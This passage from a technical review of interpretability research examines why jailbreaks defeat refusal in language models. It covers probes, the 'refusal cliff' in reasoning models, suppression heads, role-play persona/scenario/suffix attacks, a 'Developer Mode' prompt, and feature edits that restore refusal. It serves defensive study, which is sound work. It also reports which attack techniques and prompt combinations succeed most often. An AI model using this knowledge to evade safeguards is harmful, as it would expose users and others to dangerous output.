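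Much of the improvement came from the ordinary refusal examples. Chua and colleagues trained a version without the coupling and tested it on PAIR, persuasive rewriting and CodeAttack. Average attack success on Llama fell from 0.492 to 0.233 without coupling, and to 0.120 with it. Coupling accounts for about 30% of the total drop on Llama and, by the same calculation, about half on Qwen. It also helped the models answer harmless requests. In one test, Llama refused 3.5% of safe prompts after training with the full method, and 23.9% after refusal training alone, without the coupling or the penalty.

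The repair makes later jailbreaks harder to diagnose. In the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, the harm and refusal directions are now more similar, so the two readings tend to rise and fall together. If a new jailbreak lowers both readings in a repaired model, it will be difficult to tell whether it stopped the model from recognizing the harm or from committing to refuse.

### Features that differ from one attack to another

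All these readings rely on directions extracted from plain prompts still working on jailbreaks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, give some reason to doubt that they do. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, for a reported total of 10,800 attempts, and ran them on five open models. They trained probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed.

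Some of the probes were linear and others were small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. When the test prompts used the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for chance.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks at a time and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the unseen attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Only the probes for a Mistral model without explicit safety training did consistently better. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

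Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. With a linear probe, they added its weights to the model's activations or subtracted them. With a neural network, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction moved towards success or failure. Steering with the neural networks changed the models' behaviour more, which the researchers take to mean that the relevant features are non-linear. But the two kinds of probe differed only modestly in how well they predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, so a linear probe may miss less than the steering results suggest.

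The probes may have learned to recognise attack methods rather than how jailbreaks work. Methods differ greatly in how often they succeed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best 40%. The successful examples therefore come mostly from a few strong methods and the failures from many weak ones. A probe that only recognised the method behind a prompt could predict success quite well, but it would fail on a method it had never seen, as these probes did. A fairer test would compare successful and failed prompts from the same method.

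Even if attacks use different features, they could cause the same stage to fail. A cipher and a euphemism might both stop the model from registering harm, and a probe trained on one could miss the other. Kirch and colleagues' probes predict whether the model will comply. Any of the three faults could cause compliance, so their results don't show how many stages are involved. But the results are a reason to check the harm and refusal readings on each new kind of attack before basing a diagnosis on them.

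## Failures that arise during reasoning and answering

Except for Chua and colleagues' readings during the answer, the internal evidence so far was taken from the prompt, before the model had written anything. A planning fault occurs later, after the model has committed to refusing.

A language model writes one token at a time rather than making a plan and then carrying it out, so a commitment to refuse has to last from token to token, either in the activations at earlier positions or in the text already written. The table lists the ways the commitment can be lost. The tests follow from the stage model, not from a published protocol.

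| What happens | Evidence for it | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model commits to refusing while it reasons, but its answer complies | *r* is present during the reasoning, and the model refuses if researchers make it answer at that point | The reading tracked harm, not commitment |
| The answer starts as a refusal and then complies | The text shows the switch, and *r* falls sooner than in refusals that hold | The apology was only a habitual opening |
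| The answer continues because of how it started | *r* is present partway through, and the model refuses when it gets a natural place to stop | The opening kept a commitment from forming |

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a chat model's output. An attacker who got the model past those tokens met little further resistance, which helps explain why asking GPT-4 for an eager opening worked. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) starts from this finding, which concerned models that answer immediately. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words first, so there are many more points at which it can start to refuse or abandon a refusal.

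### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tested ten open models to find where reasoning models lose a refusal. Five had learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and five by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written reasoning.

The refusal score is the probability of refusal estimated by a logistic-regression probe. The probe reads the last layer's vector at the final token of the marker that closes the reasoning. It was trained on harmful requests that the model had refused, identified by stock phrases in the first 32 tokens of the reply, and harmless requests with ordinary answers. With 256 examples, the probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out data.

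Yin and colleagues then ran this probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the score on harmful requests rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, in the closing marker, a drop called the refusal cliff. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and small or absent in Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably.

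The closing marker is almost identical in every conversation, but the score falls only on harmful requests. Yin and colleagues therefore suspected that some attention heads were bringing in something from the earlier text. They isolated what each head adds to the residual stream at the cliff and scored that contribution with the probe:

$$s_{\ell,k} = w^\top \Delta x_{\ell,k} + b,$$

where $\Delta x_{\ell,k}$ is the contribution of head $k$ in layer $\ell$ with the layer's other heads set to zero, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. Most heads made little difference. A few pushed strongly against refusal, and the paper calls these refusal suppression heads.

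Switching off 3% of heads cut the attack success rate, the share of requests that drew harmful output, to below 10%. The abstract could mean 3% of the suppression heads, but the method suggests the 3% of all heads with the most negative scores, or about 31 of the 1,024 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The refusal score also rose, but this is weak evidence because Yin and colleagues used the same probe to choose the heads. The drop in harmful output is stronger evidence, but a model that had stopped writing coherent text would also produce little harmful output. They rescaled the activations to guard against this, and did not generate text with 10% of heads switched off, because the output might have become incoherent.

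They also used the cliff to choose training data. For each of 40,000 safety-training examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning, then fine-tuned the model on the 700 examples with the largest gaps. The table gives attack success rates for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Training examples | Plain requests, 8B | Plain requests, 7B | Attacks, 8B | Attacks, 7B |
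|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7% in its abstract and 1.3% in its introduction. The abstract's figure is correct, since 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75%. The comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show how much the cliff contributed, and any 700 refusals might have done nearly as well.

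The first two columns also show that these models often answered harmful requests without any attack. Such an answer isn't a jailbreak by the definition used here, so the cliff may be better evidence of why a weakly trained model complies than of how an attack defeats a well-trained one.

### What the probe reads during the reasoning

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe at one position and applied it at hundreds of others, where it may detect something else. This is more likely because harm and refusal coincide in the training data, so the probe could have learned to detect either one or a mixture of the two.

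A score that mixes harm and refusal signals could show a cliff even if no refusal was lost. As an invented example, suppose the score is $\sigma(\text{harm} + \text{refusal} - 1)$. During the reasoning, the harm signal is 4 and the refusal signal is 0, so the score is 0.95. At the closing marker the harm signal drops to 0 and the score falls to 0.27, although the model never committed to refusing. In a better-aligned model, a refusal signal of 4 appears at the marker as the harm signal fades, so the score stays at 0.95. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in prompts, where the model's vectors grouped by harm at the end of the request and by behaviour just before the reply.

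Further evidence that position matters comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which compared reasoning that ended in refusal with reasoning that ended in compliance. At each point $t$ it measured

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)},$$

the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors, divided by the total variance within the groups. In all four models, $J$ was high at the first token of reasoning, fell through the middle and rose again at the end. By this measure, eventual refusals and eventual compliance look most alike in the stretch where Yin and colleagues found the plateau. A high refusal score there would then be poor evidence that the model is going to refuse. However, two of the four models come from the families with little or no cliff, and a low $J$ doesn't rule out a good probe at those positions.

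The text of the reasoning raises the same doubt. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence in 1,018 jailbroken reasoning traces, and describes models moving from neutral deliberation to acknowledging the harm and then to working out the harmful answer. One of the models is QwQ, which Yin and colleagues also tested. If the refusal score stays high while a model is working out how to comply, the score probably tracks harm.

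Researchers could check this by training a separate probe at each position, using only harmful requests, some that the model refused and some that it answered. A probe trained this way couldn't succeed just by detecting that a request was harmful.

### Planning fault or late value fault

If the plateau reflects only recognition of harm, the model never committed to refusing, so the diagnosis is {*V*}. If it reflects a commitment to refuse, the model may have kept the commitment and failed to act on it, which is {*P*}, or it may have withdrawn the commitment before it began to answer. The stage model has no separate rule for withdrawal. A temporal diagnosis would record it as a late value fault, in which *V* works for most of the reasoning and fails near the end.

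The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted the closing marker and made the model answer. The cliff shrank and the model refused more often. So at least sometimes, the model would have refused if it had stopped reasoning earlier, which supports the idea that there was a commitment, or something close to one.

But the same result counts against a fault in the handover from reasoning to answer. The closing marker was present in both conditions, so it can't cause the loss of refusal alone, and something in the later reasoning must contribute. If the model argued for complying in that reasoning, it withdrew its commitment and the fault is in *V*. If it drafted the harmful answer there and the suppression heads then carried the draft into the reply, *P* is the better diagnosis. Switching off the heads doesn't distinguish these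 cases, because the same heads could produce either failure.

The clearest sign of a planning fault would be a reasoning trace that ends by concluding the model should refuse, followed by an answer that complies. *Chain of Risk* has a related category, "escape", for harmless-looking reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. That category is too broad to identify planning faults, because the reasoning needn't mention refusing. One of its examples starts from an innocent question about recipes in a video game.

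In other cases a refusal never forms. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated a medical model's internal processing into words as it read and answered requests. Safety concerns appeared while the model read 11 of the 14 harmful requests it refused and all six it answered. Signs of refusal appeared during all 14 refusals but none of the six answers. If the translations are accurate, those six answers are value faults, though six is a very small sample.

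A forced answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that when a dangerous question requires a multiple-choice answer, the model settles on a letter in its middle layers, whereas when the same question is open-ended, the probability of a refusal builds up gradually from layer to layer. Switching off the heads that select the letter partly restored refusal. {*P*} would be the wrong diagnosis here because *r* was never present, even though the output looks as if answering had overridden a refusal.

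### How the first sentence can settle the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested without a probe whether models decide to refuse or comply before they start reasoning. They gave four open reasoning models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and then five answers from each trace. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the models had decided beforehand, the scores wouldn't depend on which trace an answer came from.

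| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop in standard deviation is arithmetic and would appear even if the traces had no influence. If one of 25 answers happened to comply and the rest refused, the standard deviation would be about 0.20 across all 25 but would average only 0.08 within traces. This could account for a good deal of the drop in the first three models, though not in GPT-OSS-20B. Results for individual prompts are more convincing evidence that the traces influence the answers. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model always refused after three of its traces and always complied after the other two.

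The researchers then took 32 prompts of this kind for each of two models, cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. The outcomes converged gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after the first sentence in the distilled Llama model. For the identity-theft request, an opening that described someone asking the model for help led to refusal in all 15 attempts. An opening in which the model was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it gave an average compliance score of 0.98. The distilled Qwen model responded similarly to these openings, perhaps because both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

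The pattern suggests that this model refuses when it treats the request as coming from a user and complies when it treats the request as its own problem to solve. Not every opening fits, and Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't measure the model's internal representations of harm or refusal after each one. Their results therefore don't show whether the openings that present the request as the model's own problem stop it from detecting the harm, stop it from forming a commitment to refuse, or override a commitment it has already formed.

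Yin and colleagues studied the cliff in the distilled Llama model, among others. If the model's first sentence can settle the outcome, a probe may first detect the failure at the final drop, long after the failure became likely. Switching off heads at the end could still restore the refusal, even if the failure began earlier. But the 32 prompts were those on which the choice of trace mattered most, so Yin and colleagues may have been studying different cases.

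The prompt often determines whether a model complies or refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a probe on the first token of reasoning predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and type of prompt. Where it changed, three of the four models tended to comply too much, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too much.

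Reasoning can therefore weaken refusal, which fits the result from cutting reasoning short. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) also found that attacks usually succeeded more often with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, one attack's success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 22.9% to 40.2%.

### Refusals that begin and then stop

Sometimes a jailbroken model opens its answer with an apology and then complies. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) separates these "Refusal First" answers from "Direct Answer" ones, in which the model complies from the start. The experiments cover seven attacks on five older Llama and Vicuna models, none of which writes out reasoning before it answers.

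They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then looked for attention heads that push the model towards words such as "Sorry" (refusal heads) or "Sure" (affirmation heads). In Llama-2-7B, one head of each kind stood out. The table gives their activity, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful prompts and the affirmation head's normal level on harmless ones.

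| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (an optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by a search program) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

In He et al.'s figures for this model, GCG and PAIR activate the affirmation head but leave the refusal head at practically full strength. The two heads then push in opposite directions, which a researcher who measured only refusal would miss. The paper concludes that every attack strengthens the affirmation head and suppresses the refusal head, but these figures don't support the claim about suppression.

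They also tracked both signals token by token through whole answers. In a DeepInception example, the signals looked like those for a harmless prompt throughout, which points to {*B*}. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active at first and the model began to decline. Later the head's activity dropped, the probe stopped detecting refusal and the model answered the request. If the early signal reflected a real commitment to refuse, dropping it was a planning fault.

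The change in the refusal head is weaker evidence that the model abandoned a refusal than the text of the answer is. He and colleagues chose that head because it promotes words like "Sorry", which a model is unlikely to need again once it has apologised. The head was also most active early on in their example of an ordinary refusal. To show that the model had changed course, they would need to compare the jailbroken answer with an ordinary refusal at the same point, just after the apology. Their probe has the same weakness as the one in the cliff study, because they trained it at the end of prompts and then applied it to words in the answer.

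An apology may also be a stock phrase the model learned to put before sensitive answers, without reflecting any commitment. In that case the fault is in *V*. Counting such phrases doesn't help much. Yang reports that about 80% of harmful responses contained wording from a list of refusal phrases, and infers that the models knew the requests were harmful. But the list includes "never" and "is not", which are common in all kinds of text.

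### A jailbreak traced step by step

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to trace a single jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs estimate how much each internal feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) contributes to the next token. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word, gave a sentence of instructions and then declined to go into detail.

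When a user asks the question plainly, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for dangerous requests, which lead to a refusal. In the jailbreak, the model worked out each letter separately and didn't combine them internally, so it didn't represent the word until it had written it. Even then, it didn't connect the word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for making bombs at that point, the model could refuse immediately. The diagnosis at this point is {*B*}, although the researchers had to set the feature to ten times its later level, which may be far outside its normal range.

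The model recognized the request a few words later, once it had written that it was about to explain how to make a bomb. The relevant features then reached about 80% of their level on the plain request. The model still had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at that point, because it was in the middle of a sentence and the most likely next words continued it. It refused at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers had it write without punctuation, and so without sentence breaks, the jailbreak worked somewhat better.

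From the time the model recognised the request until the end of the sentence, *h* was present but the model kept answering, so the fault was in *V* or *P*. The researchers suggest that the model may have been ready to refuse and waiting for a new sentence, which would make the diagnosis {*P*}. Their method can't confirm this, because it doesn't explain why a feature stays inactive or why attention goes where it does. A diagnosis over time would be {*B*} until the model recognised the request, then {*V*} or {*P*} until it refused.

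In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) show that the start of a reply can also keep a refusal going. When they spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters, the model refused. When they changed the request to a harmless one about detecting a bomb, the model refused again and wrongly implied that the user had asked for help creating explosives. The reply began with "I do not provide", so the sentence had to continue with something the model wouldn't provide. When Chen and Lindsey suppressed the features for refusing, the model completed the sentence with "bomb detection", the user's actual topic.

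This complicates any test in which researchers write the first words of the reply. If they start a jailbroken answer with a few words of refusal and the model goes on to refuse, those words may have caused the refusal, even if the model was not already committed to refusing.

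## Restoring refusal to confirm a suspected fault

Readings of *h* and *r* suggest which stage failed during a jailbreak, but they don't show that the missing signal would have made a difference. To test that, researchers can restore the signal, rerun the jailbreak and see whether the model refuses.

Researchers usually restore refusal by steering, which adds a direction such as the refusal direction to the residual stream, or by activation patching. They have to choose how strongly to steer, because too weak a push may do nothing and too strong a push may make the model write nonsense.

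Activation patching instead copies activations from a run of the plain request, which the model refuses. The researcher saves the vectors at some layer and tokens in that run and writes them over the matching vectors in the jailbreak run, and the rest of the network computes from the copies. The researcher doesn't have to choose a strength, but each vector holds everything the model represents at that position, so the copy may restore much more than the one missing signal.

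### What a repair should do under each diagnosis

Suppose that only one stage is faulty, that it fails every time on this prompt, and that the edit restores one signal and nothing else. The stage model then gives these predictions:

| Faulty stage | After restoring *h* | After restoring *r* |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Refuses | Refuses |
| *V* | Complies | Refuses |
| *P* | Complies | Complies |

Restoring *r* brings back the refusal whether the fault is in *B* or *V*, because the edit comes after both. A researcher who restores only *r* therefore can't tell which one failed. It is better to restore *h* first, and to attribute the fault to *V* only if that doesn't bring back the refusal and restoring *r* does.

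Under the one-way rules, restoring refusal can't prove the diagnosis {*V*}, though failing to restore it can refute {*V*}. Reiter's method rules out diagnoses using contradictions, and a refusal contradicts nothing, so it adds no conflict. If the model still complies with *r* forced on, that adds a conflict, because *P* can't be working. The table supports a stronger conclusion only because it assumes that a faulty stage always fails. This assumption is a fault model, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models. Bertossi's result doesn't help, because it identifies a stage in a minimal diagnosis as a cause of the contradiction in the stage model, not of the network's behaviour.

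### Role-play and the harm signal

Chowdhury and colleagues, whose matched harmful and harmless requests were described earlier, made the most thorough set of repairs. They wrote four role-play prompts that cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a historian or a member of a red team (people who play the attacker in a security exercise). With these prompts, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests.

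To see what had changed inside the models, they compared harmful requests with their harmless partners at two places. One was the request itself. The other was the assistant start, the few template tokens that introduce the reply. At each place, let $d_0$ be the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors without role-play, and $d_1$ the same difference with role-play. Their score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

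$$\rho = \frac{d_1^\top d_0}{\lVert d_0 \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. If $d_0 = (4, 0)$ and $d_1 = (1, 2)$, the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

The table shows the range of values across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model's value is averaged over the last quarter of its layers. AdvBench and HarmBench are the two sets of requests.

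| Requests | Score at the request | Score at the assistant start |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, refusal survived | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, refusal lost | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, refusal survived | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, never refused under role-play, so it has no surviving refusals to compare. Where it stopped refusing, its AdvBench scores were 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant start.

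Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. In the stage model, it looks like {*V*}. The model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but little of that distinction reaches the place where a refusal would form.

Some of the pattern follows from how transformers work, though. Each vector reflects only the text up to that point, so role-play text after the request can't change the vectors at the request. The high scores there are therefore partly guaranteed, because only the persona and scenario text before the request could have lowered them.

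The assistant-start score is also a poor yes-or-no measure of *r*. Even when the models still refused, they had lost 60% to 74% of the original difference. That difference is between harmful and harmless requests, so it may reflect the harmfulness of the request as well as refusal.

The missing system message in the role-play runs could also explain the pattern. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so its two runs didn't differ in this way. Where refusal was lost, Gemma's AdvBench score was 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant start. Where refusal survived, the score at the assistant start was 0.26. The missing message therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but it may have contributed in the other models.

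Some role-plays left few surviving refusals to compare with the lost ones. For Llama with the threat analyst role-play, the AdvBench comparison is between 453 lost refusals and four surviving ones. The gap remained when the researchers dropped every role-play with fewer than 20 surviving refusals.

### How the parts of a role-play prompt combine

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a suffix that sets out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They then tried all eight combinations, this time with the same system-message policy. The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

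| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The scenario alone adds 5.4 points to the rate of harmful answers, and the suffix alone adds 12.5. If these effects were additive, the combination would give a rate of 31.8%, less than half the actual rate. Across all four models, the combined effect without a persona was 35.0 points larger than the sum of the separate effects. With a persona, it was 9.2 points smaller than the sum, perhaps because the persona had already produced some of the same effect.

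These interaction figures depend on an automated judge that marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. If every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, either interaction could have the opposite sign. Even then, adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, would still increase harmful answers.

A stage may therefore fail on the full prompt without failing on any part of it. A diagnosis made on a shortened prompt may not hold for the original, and a repair that works on one version may not work on another.

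### Repairs at the start of the answer

The simplest repair puts back the average difference that role-play removed. For each jailbroken harmful request, Chowdhury and colleagues changed every assistant-start vector $x$ at one layer to

$$x + \alpha\,(d_0 - d_1),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At the best layer and strength, Llama went back to refusing every request whose refusal the role-play had removed, for all four role-plays and both sets. They also did roughly the opposite on plain harmful requests, removing or reversing the part of each vector along $d_0$. In the most extreme case, that stopped 96.8% of refusals.

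These figures come from a search for promising layers. The researchers tested the directions on the same requests they used to build them, and the best results come from trying many combinations of layer and strength.

The repair didn't always work. On Qwen3 with the military role-play, editing the best of 40 layers raised refusals by only 0.2 percentage points, although the same method raised them by 99.2 points with the red-team role-play. The researchers tried only one edit strength on Qwen3, so the edit may have failed to restore *r*. If it did restore *r*, the military result would mean a fault in *P*.

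A stricter experiment used one group of requests to find how each part of the prompt shifts the assistant-start vectors on average, then reversed that shift on 258 other requests. Without a persona, reversing the scenario's shift cut harmful answers by between 13.2 and 71.7 points, depending on the model. It also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Gemma's rate rose from 1.2% to 88.6%, so it refused nearly every request in these role-plays.

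Llama's average hides two very different results. The researchers edited two neighbouring layers separately, in two role-plays each:

| Layer and role-play | Change in harmful answers | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 12, military | −31.0 points | +1.2 points |
| 12, red team | −24.8 points | +0.4 points |
| 13, military | −91.1 points | +65.5 points |
| 13, red team | −70.9 points | +67.1 points |

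At layer 12, the edit stopped a good share of the harmful answers and barely affected the harmless requests. It added the same vector to both kinds of request, so the model must still have had its own way of distinguishing them. That favours {*V*} over {*B*}, at least for the requests the edit repaired. At layer 13, the same kind of edit overwhelmed the distinction.

### Three attention heads in Llama

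Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the computations behind the effect, using only Llama and the red-team role-play. They ran each request with the suffix alone, then with both the suffix and the scenario. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the start of the assistant's turn from the first run into the second.

Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusals by 62.8 points, while refusals of harmless requests changed by no more than 0.4 points. Replacing the outputs of all the heads in that layer cut harmful answers by only 37.2 points, so replacing some of the other heads' outputs seems to partly offset the effect. Two random groups of three heads from the same layer, containing none of the selected heads, didn't reduce harmful answers. A third random group reduced them by 37.2 points,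 but it included one of the selected heads.

For the suffix, the most effective single site was the MLP in layer 10, where the same kind of replacement cut harmful answers by 33.3 points.

This is the study's best evidence that an edit can restore refusal without making the model refuse everything. It is weaker evidence about whether the edit preserves useful answers, because even before the edit, only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

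The three heads would be easier to assign to a stage if their function were clear. The researchers tested whether the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Llama refused every request for instructions but often gave harmful answers to requests for an analysis. Copying the heads' outputs from the instruction prompts into the analysis prompts lowered the rate of harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 points, as expected if the heads make this distinction. However, copying outputs between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed the rate, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads respond to wording too, so the test doesn't establish their function.

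If the heads normally carry the harm signal forward from the request, replacing them repaired *V*. If they instead carry information about the kind of task the user has set, replacing them may have changed how the model understood the request, which is closer to repairing *B*.

### LOCA's search for a small set of edits

The Safety Relay repairs use averages over many requests. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) instead examines why a single jailbreak worked. Its method, LOCA, searches for a small set of changes that makes that jailbreak fail.

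Each change follows a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe activation vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, such as "request for computer code". LOCA works at one layer at a time:

1. Run the plain request and the jailbreak. Save their vectors, $x_o$ and $x_j$, and the probabilities they give for the first token of the reply, $p_o$ and $p_j$.
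2. Pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping plain tokens to make the lengths match. The template tokens after the request pair up one to one.
3. For every token $i$ and feature direction $v$, estimate how much a change there would bring the jailbreak's prediction closer to the plain request's.
4. Make the most promising change. It replaces the part of the jailbreak vector along $v$ with the matching part from the plain request and leaves the rest alone.
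5. Recalculate the estimates with that change in place, and repeat.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{x_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^\top v\right]\left[(x_{o,M(i)} - x_{j,i})^\top v\right],$$

where $M(i)$ is the plain token paired with token $i$. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. The first bracket gives the rate at which the divergence changes as the vector moves along $v$, and the second gives how far the edit would move it. If the rate is −2 and the distance is 0.5, LOCA expects the divergence to fall by 1. It picks the pair with the most negative estimate.

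Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection of 10,800 attempts, described earlier. They kept the test pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded, and allowed up to 20 edits on each.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Average edits needed | Where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 (140 tested) | About 9 | From layer 36 |
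| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | 12 | By layer 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | 10 | Layer 22 |

On Llama, LOCA succeeded on every pair by layer 7. Two earlier ways of choosing features usually failed even after 20 edits. They averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every edit at once, whereas LOCA treats each token separately and recalculates as it goes.

"Refusal" here means only that the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal. In one failure that Kumar and Ahuja describe, the jailbroken model opened with a refusal, then announced its "Developer Mode" output and complied. LOCA had nothing to fix because the first token already matched. On Llama, the replies to the plain request and the jailbreak began with the same word in 10% of eligible pairs. The method is therefore poorly suited to planning faults that arise after the answer begins.

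An automated judge also graded full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods. But these answers came after all 20 edits, so they don't show that the first six or eight were enough to stop the harmful content.

The edits are harder to interpret because LOCA worked about as well when the researchers paired the tokens of the two requests at random. Evidently, it doesn't need to restore what the model represented at the corresponding word. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so any of them would work. If so, an edit may push the model towards refusal more than it repairs what the jailbreak changed at that token.

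### The "Developer Mode" case

Kumar and Ahuja examine one jailbreak in detail, an automatically evolved prompt that tells Llama it is operating in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally.

At layer 11, LOCA restored the refusal with two edits. The first strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, at the template token "assistant" just before the reply, after which the KL divergence was 0.77. The second weakened a feature that is active after requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, and lowered the divergence to 0.04. The researchers conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal concept linked to harm and made the request look like a harmless coding task.

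The first feature responds to harmful requests, which suggests it belongs to *h*. But it sits just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors group by whether the model refuses, which suggests it belongs to *r*. The coding feature looks more like a mistaken belief about the kind of request. So the two edits could point to {*B*} alone, or to a fault in *V* as well.

At layer 3, LOCA needed five edits. The first weakened a feature at a word in an instruction to make up missing answers. Kumar and Ahuja take this as evidence that the model treated fabricating the information as harmless, but they also describe the feature as active on generic text with no clear pattern, so the evidence is weak. Another edit weakened a feature that is active on text about newsletters and website logins. Two more, at different full stops, weakened a feature that is active on descriptions of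 chemical companies.

The model refused only after the last edit, which strengthened a feature that is mostly active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja say they probably haven't interpreted this feature correctly. A set of edits can therefore restore refusal without explaining much about how the jailbreak works.

### How an edit set differs from a minimal diagnosis

A LOCA edit set and a minimal diagnosis are both meant to be small sets that account for one failure. But LOCA builds its set greedily, adding the edit that looks best at each step, and never checks whether earlier edits are still necessary.

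Suppose the divergence starts at 4. Edit *a* alone would lower it to 3, and *b* or *c* alone would lower it only to 3.9, but *b* and *c* together would lower it to 0.1. LOCA takes *a* first and then adds *b* and *c*, so the model refuses after three edits, although *b* and *c* would have been enough. This happens because the edits interact. If each edit always contributed the same amount, taking the largest contributions first would give the smallest possible set. Recalculating after each edit helps with interactions among those already chosen, but it doesn't reveal pairs that work only together.

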